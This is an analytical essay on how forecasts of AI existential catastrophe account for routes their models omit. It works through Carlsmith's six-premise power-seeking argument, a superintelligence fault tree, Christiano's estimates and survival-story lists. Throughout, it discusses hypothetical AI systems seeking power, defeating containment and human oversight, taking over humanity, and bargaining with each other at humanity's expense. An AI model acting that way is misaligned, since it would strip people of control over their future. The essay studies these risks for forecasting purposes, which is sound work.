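# How AI risk forecasts allow for catastrophe routes their models leave out

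## What a residual is and three ways to obtain one

Since about 2020, philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have published many estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will bring about an existential catastrophe. The term covers human extinction and any other destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent loss of control over the future. Some of these estimates are direct, meaning they give one number for the whole outcome. Others are decompositions, which break the outcome into separate steps or routes, put a probability on each, and combine the results. Decompositions are easier to argue with, since a critic can accept one step and reject another. But they leave out any catastrophe their authors didn't think of or chose not to model.

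Take a forecaster who wants the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. She lists two routes. Either AI systems take power from humans, or some group of people uses AI to make a weapon that kills everyone. She puts 5% on the takeover and 5% on the weapon, with 1% for futures in which both happen, so her list comes to 9%. Now she has to decide what to add for everything else. That might be a slow handover of decisions to machines that nobody can later reverse, or it might be something nobody has described yet. The probability she adds is the residual, and the accounting behind it is one line:

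P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe by a listed route) + P(catastrophe by no listed route)

The identity holds whatever the numbers are, because every catastrophe either comes about by a listed route or does not. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly separate existential outcomes that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe from those that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. They point out that leaving out the term for the gradual cases means assuming its probability is zero. Our forecaster would likewise be assuming that unlisted routes have zero probability if she published 9% as her answer to the question "how likely is an AI catastrophe?"

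The listed routes overlap, so the forecaster's list comes to 9% rather than 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat their pathways (autonomous failure, misuse, organizational failure and competition) as neither mutually exclusive nor independent. A catastrophe with one listed cause and one unlisted cause belongs in the listed term, so the residual covers only futures in which the catastrophe has no listed cause.

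### Why a list gives a lower bound

A probability cannot be negative, so the total for a list of routes cannot exceed the probability of the whole outcome, and a model without a residual gives a lower bound. This is easier to miss for a chain of steps than for a list of alternative routes. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes conjunctive models, in which the disaster needs several conditions together, from disjunctive models, in which any one of several conditions is enough. Real disasters can mix the two forms, so that conditions A and B together cause the disaster, or condition C does so alone. Multiplying the probability of A by the probability of B given A gives a premise product that leaves out C. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies six premises in this way and calls the results lower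 bounds for this reason.

The lower bound holds only if the estimates for the listed routes are right. Suppose a better-informed person would put 4% on the forecaster's two routes combined and 3% on everything else. The total risk is then 7%, which is below the forecaster's supposed lower bound of 9%. People who defend a number as "if anything, too low" because the list is short also assume, usually without argument, that every estimate on the list is right.

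The philosopher Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, pairs this lower bound with an upper one. Some authors list the ways humanity might survive advanced AI, estimate the probability that each fails given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these probabilities. Overlooking a way to survive makes their figure for catastrophe too high, just as overlooking a route to catastrophe makes the usual figure too low. Dung proposes using both methods to set a range, and treating a lower bound above the upper bound as proof that at least one of the estimates is wrong. The proviso about the listed terms applies to both bounds.

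However many scenarios a model lists, some residual will remain, and someone has to put a number on it. Engineers who assess nuclear plants try to list nearly every way a plant could fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, and that general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings do not meet that condition. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a single "total risk" figure as the ideal for decision-makers, but its scenarios needed a lot of detail before anyone could credibly estimate them, and their selection leaned towards historically common cases. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that analysts have not anticipated many of the risks at all, so nobody can list the full set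 of events that need probabilities.

### Asking, subtracting and adding

The most direct method is to ask survey respondents for the residual. They give a probability to each listed route and to a final "other" option that covers every route not listed. Researchers have given AI experts such an option, labelled "other scenarios". Each respondent judges both the listed routes and the residual in one sitting, with the same understanding of the outcome.

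But "other" gives a respondent very little to think about. Dung objects to catch-all categories, arguing that nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some concrete idea of what might be in it. He is discussing ways to survive, but the point also applies to routes to catastrophe. Statisticians have long argued about this problem. In the Savage Forum, a 1962 discussion excerpted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015), one speaker held that a general "something else" can complete any list of hypotheses, and that this works well enough provided one can believe in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. With AI, people disagree about whether it is. Dung's objection applies less to routes in the residual that people can name but have not modelled, like the slow handover above, because a respondent can think about those.

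Some questionnaires offer no "other" option. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, had 241 language models estimate the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, and then pick its most likely primary cause from four. The picks have to add up to 100% across those four causes, so they contain no information about a residual. If "other" had been a fifth choice, a respondent who put half of the risk on loss of control and a fifth of it on "other" would still have picked loss of control, so the tally could have shown no picks for "other" even if every respondent held a sizeable residual. To measure a residual, the question has to ask for its probability.

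A forecaster can also obtain a residual by subtraction, without having to imagine any unlisted routes. She directly estimates the probability of catastrophe by any route, say 12%, and subtracts the 9% total for her list, which leaves 3%. A residual inferred this way is a leftover. A small difference between two uncertain numbers is mostly noise. If her direct estimate could reasonably have been anything from 10% to 14%, and her list total anything from 7% to 11%, the leftover could be anything from minus 1% to 7%. Any mistake in either number also changes the leftover. If she had forgotten the overlap between her two routes, her list would have totaled 10% and her leftover would have been 2%, even though her beliefs about unlisted routes were the same.

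The remaining method is to add an amount by judgement. The modeller finishes the calculation, thinks about the cases that do not fit it, and raises the result by what seems a reasonable amount, as Carlsmith does. This takes almost no effort and is better than giving the missing cases zero probability. But readers can't check the amount unless the modeller says which cases it covers and why it is not half or double the size. They also need to know which outcome it applies to. An allowance for other ways in which AI systems might seize power does not cover human misuse of AI, and a model of takeover may properly include the first and leave out the second.

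### Two adjustments that are not residuals

Forecasters change their results for other reasons, and published numbers often run these together with the residual.

A bias correction deals with steps that are on the list but may be misjudged. Carlsmith describes two ways this can happen in a long chain. People struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they rate the later ones too low. They are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so the product falls too far as steps are added. If a chain has six steps, each with a correct conditional probability of 98%, the product is about 89%. A cautious forecaster who says 90% at each step gets 53%. She has left out no route, so adding a residual would be the wrong correction.

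An outside-view adjustment applies to the whole estimate. An inside view is a judgement based on the details and causes of the case, which is what a decomposition usually records. An outside view starts from the record of similar cases, or from what other informed people believe. A forecaster might notice that detailed visions of the distant future have mostly turned out wrong, or that people as well informed as she is give much lower numbers. She might then change her total without being able to say which step is wrong.

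A residual can only raise an estimate, but the other two adjustments can raise or lower it, so combining all three can mislead readers. Suppose the forecaster raises her listed 9% to 11% to correct for bias, adds a residual of 3 points to reach 14%, then halves the total out of respect for more sceptical colleagues and publishes 7%. That 7% includes 1.5 points for unlisted routes, but a reader who sees only the original 9% and the final 7% might conclude that she allowed nothing for them.

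### Points, shares and multipliers

The same residual can look large or small depending on how an author reports it. If the listed routes total 9% and the overall estimate is 12%, an author can report the residual as 3 percentage points, a quarter of the overall estimate, or a multiplier of 1.33 on the listed total. The choice matters when someone applies the residual to a model with a different listed total. If that total is 0.9%, adding 3 percentage points gives 3.9%, while either of the other two methods gives 1.2%.

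| Case | Listed routes | Residual | Total | Share of total | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's own estimate | 9% | 3 points | 12% | 25% | 1.33 |
| Lower list total, same share | 0.9% | 0.3 points | 1.2% | 25% | 1.33 |
| Lower list total, same points | 0.9% | 3 points | 3.9% | 77% | 4.33 |

A residual expressed as a share *s* of the total risk is equivalent to a multiplier of 1/(1 − *s*), so a residual that makes up half of the risk doubles the model's result. The choice between a multiplier and a fixed number of percentage points reflects a belief about whether the unlisted routes depend on the same things as the listed ones, such as how capable AI systems become or how careful their developers are. If they do, someone who is optimistic about the listed routes should be optimistic about the rest too, and a multiplier is the natural form. If the unlisted routes have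 their own causes, a low total for the listed routes is no reason to shrink the residual, and a fixed number of points makes more sense. A multiplier can also push a high total above 100%, as 1.33 does when applied to a list total of 80%.

### Why medians neither add nor multiply

So far this section has considered a single forecaster. Surveys and forecasting platforms have many, and they usually publish the median, the middle answer, because a few extreme answers hardly move it. Metaculus, for example, bases its community prediction on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, according to its *FAQ*. Medians are a sensible summary of a single question, but they cause problems when someone does arithmetic across several questions.

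Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines each estimate the probabilities of the two steps in a route to catastrophe, multiply them, and add a residual. All three do the arithmetic correctly.

| | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Listed route | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60% | 20% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Omar | 20% | 60% | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| Ines | 20% | 20% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
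| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 9.3% | 4% | 13.3% |

In the row of medians, the listed route is 12% and the residual is 6%, which add up to 18%, but the median total is 12%. Subtracting the median for the route from the median total leaves zero, although two of the three people hold a residual of 6%. Multiplying the medians for the steps also gives the wrong figure for the route, 20% × 20% = 4%, when the median for the route is 12%. Someone who had only the medians for the steps and the total would see a gap of 8 points and might well take it for a residual. The same three people therefore appear to have a residual of 0, 6 or 8 points, depending on which medians the analyst combines. This happens because the middle person changes from column to column. Ruth is highest on step 1, and Omar is highest on step 2.

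Means do better, but only at addition. For example, 9.3% and 4% add up to 13.3%, as they should. Dietrich and List (2014) present the general result behind this in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Suppose that a group's probability for each event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event, and that if all members assign the same probabilities, the group adopts them. If there are more than two possible states of the world, the only such method that always produces consistent probabilities is a weighted average with the same weights for every event. The median meets both conditions but is not such an average, so it must break the addition rule in some cases. Averages fail at multiplication. Multiplying the mean steps in the table gives 11.1%, but the mean for the route is 9.3%. Dietrich and List describe a related failure. Even if every member of a group thinks that two events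 are independent, the events will generally not be independent under the group's averaged probabilities.

The remedy is to calculate each person's residual first and then summarize. For Ruth, Omar and Ines, the median of the three residuals is 6%. This method requires the same people to answer every question, which often doesn't happen on open platforms. A contributor to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that Metaculus predictions on related questions can be inconsistent because different users forecast on each. A residual calculated from such questions may reflect differences in who answered them as much as what those people believe about unlisted routes.

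## An amount added by judgement: Carlsmith's model and its reviewers

Carlsmith published his report in April 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to explain its views on AI in enough detail for outsiders to check. He asks how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems will permanently take power from humans because their objectives differ from what people intended. He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans using models of the world, and those models include a reasonably accurate picture of what would follow from gaining power over people.

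The argument has six premises, and the probability of each assumes that all the earlier ones are true. Thorstad (2026) gives each premise a short name in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | APS systems are feasible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
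| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in all | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
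| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which is fine for a philosophical critique, but the multiplication works only with Carlsmith's conditional versions.

The two 40% figures lower the product most. The Alignment Difficulty premise concerns only the circumstances a system will actually meet, and Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them. He still expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. On Disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, which is far short of the end of human control. He thinks the world might contain the problem at that stage, though things would look dire. His 65% for Possibility rests on his own forecast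 of AI progress, and he invites readers with a different forecast to use their own number.

### The extra point or two

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six premises to get about 5%. He says he would probably raise this "by a percentage point or two" to cover power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six. He calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled" and says differences this small are in the noise anyway.

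The unrounded product is 5.14%, so the addition brings the total to between 6.1% and 7.1%. The addition makes up 16% of the total at the low end and 28% at the high end, which is equivalent to multiplying the product by between 1.19 and 1.39. The report's abstract gives the overall estimate as about 5%, which is the product without the addition.

Carlsmith is right that the estimates are noisy. When he used low and then high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Rohin Shah, who summarized the report in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3% from his own numbers, then decided he had been too low on Power-Seeking and moved to something like 4%. That change to a single premise shifted his result by as much as the lower end of Carlsmith's addition.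 But noise can push an estimate either way, while leaving out an allowance for other routes always lowers it. Because of the noise, it isn't worth arguing over whether to add one point or two, but that is a poor reason to leave the addition out of the headline estimate.

A footnote gives three examples of what the amount covers. People might deploy dangerous APS systems unintentionally, even though the systems don't look attractive to deploy. Someone might build such systems without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. Systems that fall short of the APS definition could also seek power. The footnote ends with "and so on", so the list is not exhaustive.

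Carlsmith doesn't show how he calculated the size of the addition, but his other figures allow a rough check. Any takeover by power-seeking AI almost has to involve high-impact power-seeking that grows into a catastrophe, so the uncovered cases lie mostly in futures where Possibility, Incentives or Alignment Difficulty fails. His figures give a 79% chance that at least one of these three premises fails. Spreading one or two percentage points over 79% of futures implies a 1.3% to 2.5% chance of an AI takeover in such a future. When all three premises hold, the chance is 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 25%. His addition therefore implies that AI takeover is ten to twenty times less likely if any of the premises fails. This fits his remark that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that a premise was false.

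Whether the belief is reasonable depends mostly on Alignment Difficulty, because that premise can be false even when powerful systems are widespread. One reader of the draft described a world where careful developers find alignment easy, but a reckless teenager builds a misaligned system in a basement. Alignment Difficulty is false there, since safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones, and the danger comes from someone who takes no precautions. Anyone who thinks many people will eventually be able to build such systems should put more than a couple of percent on cases like this.

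Carlsmith allowed for a larger amount. Replying to a critic of the draft, he wrote that he did not see scenarios outside the premises as making up more than, say, half of the risk. He offered this as an upper limit rather than an estimate. At that limit, the total risk would be 10.3%, double the product, and the implied chance of takeover when one of those three premises fails would rise to 6.5%.

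### Catastrophes outside the added amount

The addition covers only other scenarios in which AI systems seek power. In a second footnote, Carlsmith excludes scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people and scenarios in which misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. The forecaster in the previous section wanted the probability of any AI-caused existential catastrophe. If she borrowed Carlsmith's 6% or 7%, she would leave out her weapon route, and her residual would have to cover more kinds of scenario than his addition does.

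The risk from misuse is unlikely to be small. Carlsmith lists eleven mechanisms by which AI systems could gain power, and another reader of the draft observed that ten of them would work just as well for a small group of people with advanced AI. Carlsmith replied that he was worried about misuse too, but wanted to keep to misalignment. An anonymous reviewer added that the two dangers are correlated, and that treating misalignment alone hides this. The correlation means that a high risk of takeover probably comes with a high risk of misuse, so a forecaster estimating the wider total should make a larger allowance for misuse if they think takeover is more likely.

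The forecaster Eli Lifland reviewed the report and gave the six steps probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the probability of any existential catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not it follows the six steps, at 35% to 40%.

| | Six premises | Total | Added | Share of total | What the addition covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 6.1–7.1% | 1–2 points | 16–28% | Other power-seeking by AI systems |
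| Lifland | 30% | 35–40% | 5–10 points | 14–25% | Every other AI-caused existential catastrophe |

Lifland's addition is about five times as large as Carlsmith's in percentage points. This is partly because it has to cover misuse and misalignment without power-seeking as well as the cases in Carlsmith's footnote. Lifland also considers AI much more dangerous in general, which would raise the probability he assigns to most routes. He gives only a single range, so readers can't tell how much each reason contributes to the difference.

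As a share of the total, though, Lifland's addition is slightly smaller than Carlsmith's, even though it covers more. If he had applied Carlsmith's multipliers to his own 30%, he would have needed 6 to 12 points for power-seeking alone, leaving little or nothing of his addition for misuse. He did think the premises miss some power-seeking cases, since his review mentions systems that people deploy even though they don't look attractive. Perhaps he thought either those cases or misuse were minor, or simply picked a round range a little above 30%. The similar shares therefore don't show that two people independently arrived at the same residual.

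*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, suggests how much risk may lie outside Carlsmith's question. Assuming that someone develops artificial general intelligence by 2070, it puts the probability of existential catastrophe at about 6% from loss of control over such a system and about 12% from all causes related to it. If the same ratio held for Carlsmith, the total from all causes would be 12% to 14%, and the missing catastrophes would account for several times the one or two percentage points he adds. The ratio is only a hint, because the categories don't match exactly.

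Most of Carlsmith's reviewers recorded no residual. Of the twelve who put numbers on the argument, nine gave probabilities for all six premises and an overall figure, and for eight of those nine the overall figure is within a percentage point of the product. Lifland is one of the eight, since his 35% to 40% estimate is for a different question. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose premises multiply to 44% and whose overall figure is 65%. His stated reasons for the difference include a worry that multiplying many steps makes the answer too low, and an argument for giving some weight to the views of pessimists. The first leads to a bias correction and the second to an outside-view adjustment, so we can infer little from the gap about how much he would allow for scenarios outside the premises.

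### When the premises change

Carlsmith gave his addition for one set of premise figures. Suppose a reader has since become certain that APS systems will be feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them. She sets Possibility and Incentives to 100% and leaves the later figures alone, since they already assume that the earlier premises are true. The product rises to 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, which is 9.9%. She then has to decide whether to keep the extra point or two fixed, scale it up with the product, or shrink it on the grounds that some of the cases it covered are no longer possible.

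The rules of probability settle this once she knows where the uncovered catastrophes were. Before the change, Possibility and Incentives were both true in 52% of futures. She has now ruled out the other 48%, along with any catastrophes in them, and everything that remains becomes more probable by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.92. So:

new residual = old residual × (share of it in futures where both premises hold) ÷ 0.52

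The residual grows by the same factor as the product if every uncovered catastrophe was in those futures, stays the same if 52% of them were, and shrinks if fewer were. The table starts from 1.5 points, the middle of Carlsmith's range.

| Where the uncovered catastrophes were | Share where both premises hold | New residual | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All where both premises hold | 100% | 2.9 points | 12.8% |
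| Only in futures where APS systems are feasible | 71% | 2.0 points | 11.9% |
| Just over half where both premises hold | 52% | 1.5 points | 11.4% |
| Evenly across all futures where an early premise fails | 39% | 1.1 points | 11.0% |
| None where both premises hold | 0% | 0 points | 9.9% |

The 71% and 39% come from Carlsmith's figures. Possibility fails in 35% of futures, Incentives fails in another 13%, and Alignment Difficulty fails in another 31%. Only the last group remains after the change. It makes up 39% of all three groups, and 71% of the two in which APS systems are feasible. Both rows are calculated as if catastrophe were equally likely in every future they count.

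This change affects Carlsmith's three examples differently. The system that someone builds out of curiosity, without strong incentives, drops out because the reader has decided that strong incentives exist. The unattractive system that people deploy anyway becomes almost twice as likely if all such cases were in futures where both premises hold. Systems below the APS threshold could become more or less likely, since they might seize power before APS systems are possible or alongside them. The most sensible range is probably between the 39% row and the 71% row, because futures without APS systems surely contain some takeover risk, but less than the others. The residual stays between 1.1 and 2.0 points in that range, so keeping the amount fixed is a better approximation than scaling it up.

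The answer would be different if she changed a later premise. Suppose she loses confidence that governments could contain a large AI failure and doubles Disempowerment from 40% to 80%, which doubles the product to 10.3%. Governments would also have to contain a reckless teenager's system or one below the APS threshold, so nearly every uncovered route becomes more dangerous for the same reason. The addition should therefore roughly double too, to between 2 and 4 points. Someone who lowers Disempowerment should shrink the addition. One of the twelve reviewers put Alignment Difficulty at 0.1% and Disempowerment at 0.5%, and reached a total of 0.00002%. Adding Carlsmith's point or two would raise that total at least 50,000-fold, and nearly all of the new total would come from an allowance made by someone who disagrees with the reviewer about how easily AI could disempower humanity.

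### Revisions since 2021

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He wrote that his probabilities for the argument had shifted, but he gave no new figures for the premises and left the old ones in the text. Shorter timelines alone cannot explain the increase. Complete certainty about Possibility would raise the original product only to 7.9%, so he must also have raised a later premise, allowed more than two points for uncovered scenarios, or done both.

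It isn't clear whether the 10% includes a residual for scenarios that the six premises miss. In the report's introduction, the note follows an estimate for scenarios in which all six premises are true, but in the section on probabilities, the revised figure is for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which would include a residual. In 2021 the two quantities differed by a point or two. The revised figure has no upper limit and no breakdown, so readers can't calculate the residual by subtracting one quantity from the other. Anyone who wants an itemized estimate from Carlsmith has to use the earlier one, which he has abandoned.

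*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes a condensed version of the argument, which Carlsmith had earlier released as *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*. Thorstad takes his statement of the premises from the 2025 chapter, which still has six premises and a 2070 deadline. After asking Carlsmith for feedback, rileyharris (2023) gave his estimate in *Summary* as more than 10% by 2070. The summary covers the condensed version but also draws on the long report, so its figure may just repeat the one in the 2022 note.

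In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in late 2025, Carlsmith put the probability that the technology AI companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He also wrote that working through the best plan he could find for building superintelligence safely had made him more pessimistic. But "double digits" covers everything from 10% to 99%, and he didn't set a deadline or limit the estimate to power-seeking. It could therefore include the misuse he left out in 2021. If it is higher than the 2022 figure, that may be only because it covers more kinds of catastrophe over a longer time.

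## How other published AI risk models treat routes they do not list

Carlsmith assigned a probability to the routes his premises miss, but described only three of them. Five years earlier, Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) presented a diagram with labelled places for unlisted routes at several levels, but no probabilities.

### Catch-all branches in a fault tree

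The diagram is a fault tree, a tool engineers have long used to study nuclear plants. It starts with the disaster at the top and branches down into the events that could cause it, with a logic gate at each branching point. Under an AND gate, all the events must happen, so the analyst multiplies their conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith does with his premises. Under an OR gate, any one event is enough. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies the chances that each will not happen and subtracts the product from 1.

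At the top of Barrett and Baum's tree, a superintelligent AI gains power over humanity and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen: AI can become superintelligent by improving itself, someone builds a "seed AI" that starts the process, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Further down, the tree branches into alternatives. A seed AI might have a novel design or copy a whole human brain, and a catch-all branch, "other seed AI", covers anything else. The novel designs have their own catch-all.

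Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because many of the inputs were highly uncertain and would have taken much more research to estimate. To illustrate the effect of a missing branch with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that someone builds a seed AI with a novel design, an independent 5% chance that someone builds one that copies a brain, and a 25% chance that the other five conditions hold if anyone builds either.

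| Branches in the tree | Chance of a seed AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The two listed kinds of seed AI | 24% | 6.0% |
| The same, plus a 5% chance of another kind of seed AI | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| The two listed kinds, plus a 5% chance of catastrophe without any seed AI | 24% | 10.7% |

Leaving out the other kind of seed AI lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point, because a catastrophe from that system would still require the five remaining conditions. Leaving out a route that bypasses the seed AI lowers it by nearly five. Barrett and Baum have no catch-all for such routes. They restrict the tree to AI that repeatedly improves itself, though they acknowledge that other AI scenarios could also do great harm. They also assume, for the sake of the analysis, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas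 Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as one of their three existential endpoints. Filling in every catch-all in the tree would therefore still leave out gradual disempowerment and most kinds of misuse.

A missing branch under an AND gate has the opposite effect, making the estimated risk of catastrophe too high. Barrett and Baum divide human attempts to make the AI's goals safe into mathematical proofs before launch, training while the system improves itself, and a catch-all for other attempts. Any one success makes the goals safe, so the catastrophe requires all three to fail. Suppose they fail independently. If proofs and training each have a 70% chance of failing, both fail 49% of the time. Including other attempts with an 80% chance of failing lowers the chance that everything fails to 39%. A model without the catch-all would keep the 49% figure because it assumes that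 nothing else could work.

At one point in the tree, Barrett and Baum couldn't tell which gate to use. They list three measures that developers might build into a seed AI (safe goals, stable goals and openness to training), followed by a catch-all, "other seed AI measures". Any one of these might be enough, or a safe system might need them all. If each of the four independently has a 50% chance of failing and one success is enough, the three named measures all fail 12.5% of the time, and including the catch-all lowers that to 6.25%. If the system needs every measure, at least one of the three fails 87.5% of the time, and including the catch-all raises that to 93.75%. Barrett and Baum mark such points "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version of the gate a probability. Until someone does, it is unknown whether accounting for unlisted measures should raise or lower the estimated chance of failure.

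The part of the tree on failed attempts ends in thirty nodes, which combine three kinds of attempt, five kinds of failure and two periods of time. Fourteen of these nodes fall under at least one catch-all, either because the attempt is of some other kind or because it fails in some other way. Anyone running the tree with real numbers would have to supply nearly half the inputs for this part without a description of what they cover, which Dung says nobody can do.

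*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and the relationships between them. The project's members started from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, reviewed the literature and consulted experts. Their software can take probability estimates, and the accompanying posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, present the model as a preliminary version that might help with exploration, planning or decisions. The report's abstract offers a structure for other people's estimates but gives no total probability of catastrophe, so there is no published figure to correct for missing routes. Because the map is built from existing debates, it includes questions experts disagree about, such as whether people could contain a powerful system, but omits routes that nobody has argued about. A user can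 add a blank node for such routes but must then estimate its probability.

### The 24 points in Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, published estimates in April 2023 that include a large allowance for catastrophes other than AI takeover. He put the probability of takeover at 22%. He gave a 46% probability that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for slightly less than half of that total, which leaves 24 percentage points for other catastrophes.

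*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his breakdown of those 24 points. Nine are for most humans dying for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism, and 15 are for messing things up "in some other way" during a period of fast technological change. Christiano gives examples of these other ways (people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments) but leaves the list open. The 15 points are the closest thing to an "other" option in his estimate and make up a third of its total. He doesn't divide them between his examples and routes he hasn't named, so the unnamed routes could account for almost none of the 15 points or almost all of them.

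He told readers to treat all his percentages as having half a significant figure. He explained that only one of them, the 15% he gave to takeover by AI systems that humans build, had much to do with his day job. He had thought about the rest only in passing. (Takeover by systems that AI builds later makes up the other 7 points of the 22%.) His estimate is also hard to compare with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 because it has no calendar deadline. Its ten years start when someone builds powerful AI.

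Christiano's figures would make a poor rule of thumb for other models. His total is 2.1 times his figure for takeover, so a modeller who applied that ratio to a 10% chance of takeover would put catastrophe of every kind at 21%. That estimate would rely on the numbers Christiano considered least carefully. It would also attribute to AI some disasters that he may not have blamed on it, since a society changing very fast can make unwise commitments for many reasons.

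One person who replied to Christiano set aside a third of the probability for futures that might not fit any of the reply's categories, and gave 31% to doom and 36% to things turning out fine. Some of the futures in that third are good, so the whole third cannot be added to the risk. If they go badly as often as the others do, the probability of doom rises from 31% to 46%. The total could range from 31%, if they all go well, to 64%, if none do. Reporting the third separately makes sense for someone who is unsure whether their categories fit the future at all, but readers who want a single probability then have to decide how to split it.

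People still cite Christiano's total without its breakdown. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists his estimate as about 50% in an economic model of AI takeover, although takeover made up less than half of his total.

### Lists of ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists the ways humanity could survive rather than the routes to catastrophe. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so (oversight). The risk is the product of the four conditional chances of failure, or 6.25% if each is 50%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of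 destruction is significant, at least 5% on fairly conservative assumptions.

Dung replied with a story that doesn't fit the list. Many superhuman AI systems might exist at once, some of them misaligned and out of human control, and humanity might survive because the rest would resist any system that tried to take over. If *s* is the chance that this works when the other four stories have failed, the corrected risk is the old risk multiplied by (1 − *s*). The table applies two values of *s* to five sets of illustrative estimates from Cappelen and colleagues.

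| Chance of success for each story, in order | Risk with four stories | With a fifth, *s* = 20% | With a fifth, *s* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.005% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 38.3% | 23.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 52.5% | 32.8% |

If someone gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of success, adding a fifth with more than a 20% chance brings their estimate of the risk below 5%. The fifth story reduces every estimate by the same proportion, so the most pessimistic estimates fall by the most percentage points.

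The value *s* is the chance that rival AI systems would hold one another in check, given that nothing has stopped the technology, the systems' own goals have not protected humanity and human oversight has failed. Systems that can get past every human safeguard may also be good at making deals with each other at humanity's expense, so *s* could be low even if it sounds plausible in general that rival systems would check one another.

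Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their list might be incomplete. They leave it to the reader to add an option for "other survival stories", but see no obvious reason why it would vindicate the most optimistic estimates. Dung thinks the extra option would not solve the problem. A list can be logically complete and still produce a wrong estimate, because a scenario affects the estimate only if the estimator has thought about it. For example, if oversight were defined broadly enough to include AI systems that restrain each other, the list would include Dung's story. But someone who had given oversight a 50% chance while picturing only human inspectors would still say 50%, and would still overestimate the risk.

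Replying to critics in December, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) accept the fifth story and agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for an unlisted reason.

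The comparison works for parties because everyone has seen enough people miss them to know the usual reasons, but nobody has seen even one civilization survive the arrival of superhuman AI. In the same set of replies, Cappelen and colleagues also accept a story that the original list lacked, in which aligned systems bargain with misaligned ones for a share of resources that keeps humans alive. They have a case that this story is weaker than it looks, since the systems might fight instead, or the aligned ones might be less capable than their rivals. But they attach no probability to it, so their view that the overestimate is small rests on their confidence in the list.

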